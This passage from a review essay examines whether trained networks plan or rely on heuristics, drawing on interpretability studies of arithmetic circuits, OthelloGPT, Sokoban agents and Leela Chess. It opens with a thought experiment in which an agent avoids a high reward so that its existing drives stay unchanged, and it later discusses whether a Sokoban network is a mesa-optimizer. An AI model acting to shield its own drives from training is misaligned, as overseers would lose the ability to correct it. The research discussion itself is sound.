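He illustrated the importance of exploration with an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for reaching a raspberry. It then finds a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent can foresee that eating the blueberry would change its future behaviour, its existing drive towards raspberries might lead it to avoid the maze. It would then never receive the larger reward, so that reward could not change its behaviour. A critic answered that an agent with such foresight would also predict the larger reward and pursue it, and said he expected the planning algorithm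 EfficientZero to do this. But programmers designed EfficientZero to predict reward and search for more of it, so its behaviour is weak evidence about what a network without that design would learn.

The two sides are partly describing different stages of training. Shard theory is more convincing about what training strengthens first. The critics are right that early drives need not last, since training can replace a mechanism that leaves errors with one that corrects them. However, their argument works only if the drives leave some reward unearned, because reward alone does not favour replacing a set of drives that already earns the maximum with a single objective.

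### Search built from heuristics

Search and heuristics can work together. One participant in the discussion of Vendrov's post expected networks to learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search more efficiently. A network could use heuristics to generate candidates, estimate how good each one is, or determine when to stop searching.

Heuristics can also make up the search itself. A network could hold one number for each cell of a maze in each layer. It starts by marking the exit. In each later layer, it marks every unmarked open cell next to a marked one and records the layer number for that cell. After 50 layers, it has recorded the distance to the exit for every cell within 50 steps, and the agent only has to move to a neighbour with a lower number.

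Each layer applies a simple local rule that involves no plan. Repeated 50 times, the rule carries out breadth-first search, which explores all cells at one distance before moving on to the next. A researcher who examined a single layer would find only a heuristic, and would have to follow the marks through the layers to find the search. The example also shows that search does not need many sequential steps for each candidate, because the network can extend thousands of routes in parallel.

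Some researchers go further and propose that everything a network computes is a combination of heuristics. This claim is difficult to refute, because any computation can be broken into simple rules if enough of them are allowed. It is informative only if it restricts how the rules combine. For example, a set of rules that each recognise a familiar kind of maze should fail on unfamiliar kinds, while the marking rule should work in any maze whose exit is within 50 steps.

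### Why a world model is not yet search

A planner needs some way to predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at enough long-term goals must have learned such a model. Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the probabilities of moving between them are fixed, and that the agent can observe every state and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent receives a goal as input and always acts the same way in the same circumstances.

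A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent on every goal up to that depth. Richens and colleagues show that one can then work out the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

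√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent's first action must commit it to one of two outcomes over the next 100 pulls: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If it changes its choice when k is about 30, the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for other actions and states recovers a model of the whole environment.

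With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one still reveals P to within 0.07 if it maintains that rate to a depth of 1,001. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the maximum error at δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such transitions.

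Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate goals doesn't need to encode these probabilities. An agent that always pulls the lever more likely to open the door behaves the same way whether the levers work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. We can tell from its choices which lever is better, but we can't put a limit on either probability.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or cannot observe everything, and to agents with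 a narrower range of goals. The model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate.

As Richens and colleagues say, the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model but does not establish what the agent does with it. It therefore doesn't show that the agent searches, or even that it uses the model. The method reconstructs the model from the agent's responses to many goals, without using the network's internals. A huge lookup table with the right action for every state and goal would pass the same test, although it predicts nothing while running.

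The term "world model" can add to the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it covers everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens and colleagues use the term more precisely, for an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with a known limit on its error. A network that held this estimate in its activations could still use it to calculate an action directly, as the guided missile may do.

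The theorem strengthens the case for search when combined with limited capacity. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no network could store an action for every deep goal. A network that handled them all would have to compute its actions from something more compact, and a model with a planning procedure is an obvious candidate. But the theorem assumes that the agent is already competent at many goals. The maze agent cannot receive a new goal, so the theorem does not imply that it has learned a model.

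### When each side expects planning

Both sides expect planning to become more likely as tasks vary more, provided the variation leaves few shortcuts. In a maze task, for example, random walls make route planning useful, but if the exit is always in the same corner, a simple rule remains useful however many mazes there are. Varying the goal should also favour planning, because rules tuned to one destination stop working. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the presence of people may have a similar effect, since a system that predicts people has to reason about how they pursue their goals. Training on human text could therefore make a language model more likely to represent planning, even if its training objective is only to predict the next word.

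Serial depth, the number of steps a network can carry out in sequence, limits what it can search. The marking network above needs at least one layer for each step of the route, so with 50 layers it cannot connect the exit to an agent 200 steps away. Defenders of search expect deeper networks to use the extra layers for longer plans where planning helps. If Vendrov's argument is right, the networks will do so only when planning reduces the loss more than better heuristics would.

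A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and keeps its intermediate results. It can store the marking rule once and run it 200 times, so the search program is compact and has enough time to finish. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to favour mesa-optimizers, and recursion is also most useful in these networks. A language model that reasons in writing gains a similar loop, because each new word can depend on everything it has already written. Some of its search may appear in the text, as it did when GPT-5.5 listed paths through a maze, even if no single pass through the network performs a search.

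The division of computation between training and use also matters. Heavy computation during training and a need for fast answers favour heuristics worked out in advance, while search is more useful if the model can spend a long time on each problem. Adding a search algorithm by hand weakens the pressure to learn one, because a learned search would then improve performance less.

The two sides therefore make similar predictions for a recurrent network that solves randomly generated puzzles. They differ more over a single pass through a language model. The task there is extremely varied, which favours search, but the number of layers is fixed and much text follows familiar patterns.

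## Heuristics found inside trained networks

In the last section's marking example, each layer applied only a local rule, yet fifty layers together carried out a search. Researchers have looked for such rules in real networks and investigated what the rules compute together. They have studied arithmetic most closely, because every sum has a right answer and people already know algorithms for finding it.

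### Subtracting 68 from 226

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had received extra training on arithmetic. The prompts were short problems with whole numbers up to 300, such as "226 − 68 =". Each answer was a single token, so the model had to produce it in one pass. The researchers kept only problems the model answered correctly.

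The researchers first used activation patching to find the circuit, replacing one component's output at a time with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". Only a few attention heads mattered. In Llama3-8B, three general-purpose heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons in each transformer layer that process one position at a time, then produce the answer there. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations.

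In the MLPs of the model's second half, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct arithmetic answers. Each neuron is active for certain inputs and raises or lowers the scores of certain tokens. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by type of heuristic. Some are active when one of the two input numbers or the result falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder or contains certain digits. Others are active when the two input numbers are equal. In division, some promote a small set of results.

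Several of these neurons take part in computing 226 − 68 = 158. In the first layer, neuron 7101 is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and neuron 8969 is active for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. The attention heads carry information about both numbers to the equals sign. Some later neurons depend on a single fact about one number, such as 226 being even, and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer. In layer 24, neuron 12439 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.

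None of these rules determines the answer alone. But suppose that one more neuron promotes results ending in 8, and another promotes results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The range rule fits 31 numbers. Of these, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and only 158 leaves the right remainder. If each rule adds one point, 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if at least 60% of the problems that fitted the rule were among those that activated it most. This threshold is easier to reach by chance when the rule is broad. About 9% of the subtraction problems have a result from 150 to 180, so an unrelated neuron would score about 9% on that rule. About half of the problems start with an even number, so the same neuron would score about 50% on that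 rule. The 91% may therefore overstate how many neurons have a clear role.

Ablation provides better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. The fall was not larger partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from all the types that fitted a given problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from other types.

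On average, more neurons matched the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than the problems it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain its mistakes. However, the neurons matching the problems it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

To see when the heuristics formed, Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest at which it did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final roles accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint. They found no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier mechanism or were later replaced themselves, unlike in the grokking networks, where one mechanism replaced another.

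### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described very similar models differently. They had GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. In the activations for single numbers, they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and one that rises steadily. They added a pattern with a period of 100 and called the combination a generalised helix, which places each number on four circles and a line. For example, 36 and 46 share a position on the circle with period 10 but are a tenth of a turn apart on the circle with period 100.

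To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix's approximation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix.

They proposed that the models add numbers with the "Clock" algorithm, the same addition of angles that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

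Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into a third. The evidence was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, even though that model solved 98% of the sums and the other two solved about 80%. They therefore acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods that a model combines. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, a generic nine-dimensional summary of the activations captured more of what the model used than the helix did.

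Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability. Their graphs of how the model computes 36 + 59 contain two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other finds its last digit using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the first pathway narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the last digit identifies it as 95.

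The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised table, but the model uses it well beyond written sums. It is active when the model reads a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It also helps the model work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 provide an intermediate result that later steps multiply. The graphs describe a substitute model, but the interventions support this part of them.

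### One mechanism described at two levels

The three accounts conflict less than they appear to. A neuron that is active for results ending in 8 is active once in every ten numbers, so "digit rule" and "wave with period 10" both describe it. The estimates of size and last digit that Lindsey describes could likewise come from a slow wave and a fast one. Nikankin's and Kantamneni's groups both attribute most of the computation to a small fraction of the neurons in middle and late MLPs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, but consider them only part of a larger mechanism. The remaining dispute is whether the rules act independently or as parts of one calculation.

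In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle and could have found the answer by moving halfway round it.

Patching supports this account. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved activations from a months question into an addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large. Even when the model had answered the months question wrongly, the transferred activations produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes came from converting the sum back into a month.

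Just 28 neurons do most of the addition in layer 18. Switching them off lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP lowered it only to 86%. Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. For example, one is active when an even number plus an odd number gives an odd result. But the neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle with that period.

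For 6 + 8, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 4, which fits 4, 14 and 24, and circles with longer periods distinguish between these. The circle with period 2 is redundant in principle, since a number's last digit already shows whether it is even, but it makes the answer more precise. When the researchers switched off the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

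So a neuron can follow a simple rule while its group carries out a step of an algorithm. This does not settle the dispute for arithmetic in general, and Feucht and colleagues, who studied only addition in one model, do not claim that it does. When they changed the circles to control the answer, they also had to make them much larger than normal. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, acknowledges this in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* and calls the account compelling but incomplete. Multiplication may work differently, since Nikankin's circuit for it needed 20 attention heads, compared with 6 for each of the other operations.

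Finding circles in another model would not prove that it uses the same algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all the language models it studied have periodic representations of numbers, but that models sharing these representations can still differ fundamentally in functional structure.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that in three Llama-3 models, a compact set of heuristic neurons handled the same calculation whether it was written as symbols, Python code or a word problem. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. This shows that later layers can use the same neurons' output in every format, but it doesn't establish what caused the errors, because the copied activations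 may already have contained the answer.

We would expect this reuse from the neural race described earlier, since sums of every kind help train a shared addition mechanism.

### When a sum of rules is an algorithm

A network that contains rules may still be using an algorithm. Even column addition needs a table of a hundred digit sums and a rule for carrying. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how neurons in small networks add correctly by a kind of majority vote among waves.

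A set of rules implements an algorithm over some range of inputs if the rules reliably compute intermediate values and later rules use those values regardless of how they were produced. In column addition, for example, 7 + 5 and 9 + 3 both produce a carry of 1, and the next column treats that carry the same way in either case. In a patchwork, each rule maps its own input pattern towards an output, and their combined output is right only where the rules happen to agree. A network can also fall between the two, computing the right intermediate value for most inputs and using it in most contexts.

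One test is to swap activations between inputs. The answer should stay the same if the inputs share an intermediate value, and change accordingly if they don't. Llama's addition passes this test in many of Feucht's experiments, but far from all. Llama seems to be carrying out an algorithm imperfectly.

Nikankin's ablations are less useful for distinguishing an algorithm from a patchwork of heuristics, because damage limited to matching problems is consistent with both. For example, deleting 6 + 8 from the table used in column addition would cause errors only in problems with those two digits in the same column.

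Another test is whether a principle connects the rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes networks trained on modular addition as moving from disconnected facts to the rule that links them. If such a rule exists, researchers should be able to replace individual neurons with a common formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons, fitting the input to each one with waves in the two numbers being added and their sum. The fitted neurons retained about 75% of the real ones' performance. A common formula therefore describes much of what these neurons do, although they fitted its parameters separately for each neuron.

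A network's errors on harder problems can also reveal the method it uses. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, attribute language models' addition errors to a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead for a carry. To write the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, a model using this heuristic checks the tens digits, which add up to 9. They produce a carry only if the units do, and the heuristic ignores the units.

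With random digits, this ambiguity affects 10% of sums of two numbers and 20% of sums of three, where the units can carry 2. Baeumel and colleagues found that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more. These failures all come from an incomplete procedure for carrying, whereas failures in a collection of unrelated rules could have unrelated causes. *Close enough?* (2026) cites a similar explanation for errors in ten-digit sums, which tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary.

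Small transformers can learn an accurate procedure for addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one to add six-digit numbers and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network learned to add and subtract accurately, using the copied circuits for both. By contrast, the neuron-level studies of language models used problems whose answers fit into one token, so they can't show whether the mechanisms they found extend to longer numbers.

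### The board inside an Othello network

An intermediate value can also describe a situation, such as the position of the pieces in a game. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same player. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or the board. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to memorise. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network has 25 million parameters and predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

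Researchers first used nonlinear probes to read the Othello board from the activations of a network trained to predict moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes are enough if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed which moves the network predicted. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that all of them learned the board's layout.

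*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer network represents the Othello board linearly, but only deeper networks use the representation to predict moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, reports that OthelloGPT works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This rule does not check the colours of the discs, which determine the actual flips, so it can be right only in some positions and other rules must make up for its errors.

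OthelloGPT computes the board with a patchwork of heuristics, but the way it uses the result is closer to an algorithm, because its predictions draw on the same representation of the board. A probe that reads the board accurately can't be used to detect this difference. Nikankin and colleagues consider their own result on arithmetic more surprising, since local rules might be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but a single heuristic is unlikely to cover all of arithmetic.

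### Taxi routes and orbits

A network can make accurate predictions without a coherent representation of the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this without looking inside the network. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same intersection by different routes. The same onward routes are open to both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for each. It should also distinguish situations that allow different continuations.

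The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always predicted legal turns, but they did poorly on these two tests. The street map reconstructed from a network's output contained streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over others. When the researchers forced detours by replacing about 1% of a network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

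An Othello network trained on randomly generated games did well on the same kind of test, but one trained on championship games did poorly, although both nearly always predicted legal moves. Random games include many positions that strong players avoid. Rules that work only in ordinary games fail in those positions, so training tends to correct them. With narrower data, a patchwork of such rules can have almost no training error and still be wrong about much of the board or the map.

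In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational forces on the planets and searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces. The formula they found was not Newton's law, in which force falls with the square of the distance, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas.

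A network could predict orbits from the geometry of ellipses without representing force at all, so this network's failure to learn Newton's law does not show that it relies on a patchwork of heuristics. The change in formula between samples is better evidence, since it suggests that the network did not apply any one law of force. But fine-tuning tests how readily the network learns a new task from its existing representations, so the changing formulas could partly reflect the limited fine-tuning data.

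The researchers also applied this method to Othello. When they fine-tuned networks on new questions about the board, the networks tended to treat different boards as alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. This is consistent with the probing results, because the activations can contain the full board even if the distinctions that most affect new learning are the ones needed to predict the next move.

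### Fractured representations

Two networks can produce exactly the same output and still be organised very differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Some of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing which ones should produce variants. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the colour there, so it encodes one picture. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train other networks to produce the same pictures.

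The trained networks closely reproduced the evolved networks' pictures, but changing a weight affected the two kinds of network differently. In an evolved network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the trained version, changing a single weight tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to parts of the face.

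Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network computes one regularity, such as the left-right symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled if features that should vary separately affect one another. They hypothesise that large models trained by gradient descent may also have such representations, which could limit how well these models generalise and learn new tasks.

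This comparison does not isolate gradient descent as the cause. The evolved networks passed through many earlier pictures that people had found interesting, while the trained networks had only the finished picture as their target. Being able to open a mouth or change both eyes together also does not help a network produce one fixed image. Varied training data could reward that kind of organisation.

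The evidence from language models does not support the hypothesis in its broadest form. A fractured arithmetic system would have separate adders for numbers, months and hours, but Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for most of the computation in all three. The taxi networks fit the hypothesis better, since they treat the same intersection differently depending on the route taken to reach it. But these cases come from different models and tests, and nobody has measured how common each kind of organisation is across the skills of a large language model.

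## Planning found inside trained networks

A network could make a long series of good moves without planning any of them, just as the taxi networks predicted legal turns without a coherent map. Researchers have therefore proposed stricter tests for planning.

### Two tests for planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements for planning by an agent that acts in an environment. The agent must form plans, defined as sequences of possible future actions, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. Probes can detect information about an agent's future actions in its activations. Researchers can test for evaluation by tracking that information while the agent computes and checking whether bad plans disappear or improve. They can test for influence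 by changing the information and checking whether the agent carries out the altered plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, proposed a test for planning in language models with two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must cause the model to produce a context that leads up to the word, which they call backward planning.

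This is stricter than asking whether a probe can predict future words. If a model is listing even numbers and has reached 4, a probe could easily predict that 10 is coming, but the model needs no plan to write it. Hanna and Ameisen also give the example of a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was, so the representation probably has no effect on the model's choice of "is".

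Neither test requires a network to compare several plans before acting, so evidence of planning is not necessarily evidence of search. A network that forms a single plan and follows it could pass the language-model test, and one that also abandons a plan that fails could pass the test for agents.

### How a Sokoban network builds a route

The most detailed evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so a careless early move can make a level impossible. Both groups described here studied the DRC, a type of recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It was trained model-free, meaning it had no built-in simulator of the game to plan with.

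For every move, the DRC runs a stack of three layers three times, and it keeps its intermediate results from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates each square using only that square, its immediate neighbours and a summary of the whole board. Detailed information therefore travels about one square per layer, as it did in the network that marked distances in a maze.

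Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. Adding activations from neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square in that square's activations.

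The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch these routes develop, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In one level, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed its planned target for a box.

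These are selected examples, so the researchers also measured the effect of extra computation. In 1,000 levels they made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 more runs through its layers. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour became more accurate over those runs. The board did not change while the agent stood still, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

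To test whether the plans influenced behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then edited the activations, adding the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and its direction for an arrow at the start of the long one. The edits targeted the agent's path in one set of levels and a box's path in the other. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

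| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely between the random probes but were much lower on average. Editing the stored plan therefore usually changes what the agent does for the rest of the level.

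### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC, trained for 2 billion steps, and found they could read its plans without probes. Many individual channels correspond to one direction of movement. For instance, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when the box is on that square. Of the 59 path channels, 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent and 29 combine several directions. Erasing the path channels more than halved the rate of solved levels in the ablation described earlier.

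Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the plan for the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, and then the plan moves to a short-term channel.

Because single channels have clear meanings, the researchers could work out from the weights between them how the network constructs a route:

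1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and target, which gives it short pieces of path to start from.
2. Small sets of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece by one square at a time. Some work forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. Weaker kernels allow turns, so the network tends to continue straight until something is in the way.
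3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stops a path from running through them.
4. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along a path that has hit an obstacle, which erases its last few squares and lets an alternative develop.
5. If two directions compete at the same square, their short-term channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

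All of these steps occur in a 20-by-20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight up. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. A negative value then spread back towards the junction, the other branch became active, and the path met the one growing forwards from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it.

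They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan weakened sharply next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between directions.

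This network forms plans, rejects unworkable ones and acts on the result. It can also keep several alternatives active at once. In a level with two equally good routes for one box, both routes were visible until one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for that suppression, both stayed active. This counts as search under any definition that requires a network to consider alternatives before acting.

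It is less clear what the network compares. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions scored higher. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network represents this penalty by starting it with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter route. Normally, a shorter route joins up first and so is chosen, which makes the network appear to measure length.

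Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. They treat the values in the path channels as a learned estimate of how good each move is. This is plausible because the values spread from targets and obstacles and determine which path survives. But Hubinger's definition requires an objective represented inside the network, and the path channels contain no measure of how long a plan is. One could equally describe the network as following a procedure that usually finds short routes, with the preference for short routes built into it.

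### Larger boards and other networks

The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. It could solve the level with the junction at 20 by 20, but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 because the values in its path channels faded before the two ends of the route met. Taufeeque and colleagues tried strengthening the weights that maintain and extend paths. They report in the main text that multiplying these weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, but in the appendix they give the successful factor as 1.2 and report that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop.

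They derived the repair from their account of the mechanism, so its success supports that account with either figure. One would not expect such a change to make a collection of rules for familiar board layouts work on a much larger board. The repair has limits, however, since on a zigzag level it raised the largest size the network could solve only from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. Training had made the paths about as durable as the training boards required, as one would expect if a mechanism grows only while growth improves the score.

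In the saved versions of the network, the weights behind the competition between directions had their final pattern after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. Bush and colleagues examined the first 50 million steps of their own network's training and found that extra thinking time helped it solve more levels only once the probes could read its plans reliably. So planning can develop without a long period of heuristic play first. A path-building mechanism may develop in useful stages, since even a path of two or three squares helps with a box close to its target, but neither group tested this explanation.

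The main reservation is that the DRC's design suits this kind of planning unusually well. It has a memory shaped like the board, updates squares from their neighbours, and runs the same weights many times. Both sides of the debate about search would expect such a network to plan on varied puzzles with few shortcuts.

Other evidence reduces this concern only slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more training runs, all with the same design. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, a standard image network that normally has no recurrence. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

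Even in Sokoban, the mechanism is only partly understood. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the plan in ways unrelated to finding the best solution.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that takes a position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass, without recurrence. A similar Leela network playing without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

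The researchers wanted positions in which simple heuristics would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move, and discarded those that a much smaller Leela network could solve. They also discarded puzzles that the full network got wrong, because in those cases they would not have known which line of play to look for inside it. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

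The researchers counted both players' moves, so the "third move" is the player's own second move. They thought that if Leela looks ahead, it might store information about that move at the square where the piece will land. Leela processes each of the 64 squares like a token in a text, so they could test this by patching one square at a time. The replacement activations came from a slightly altered position, for example with a pawn added. They chose alterations that ruined the winning move but hardly affected a smaller network's choice, so that patching would target whatever Leela could do and the smaller network could not.

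In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. The third move's square therefore has an unusually large influence on the first move, even though nothing has happened there yet.

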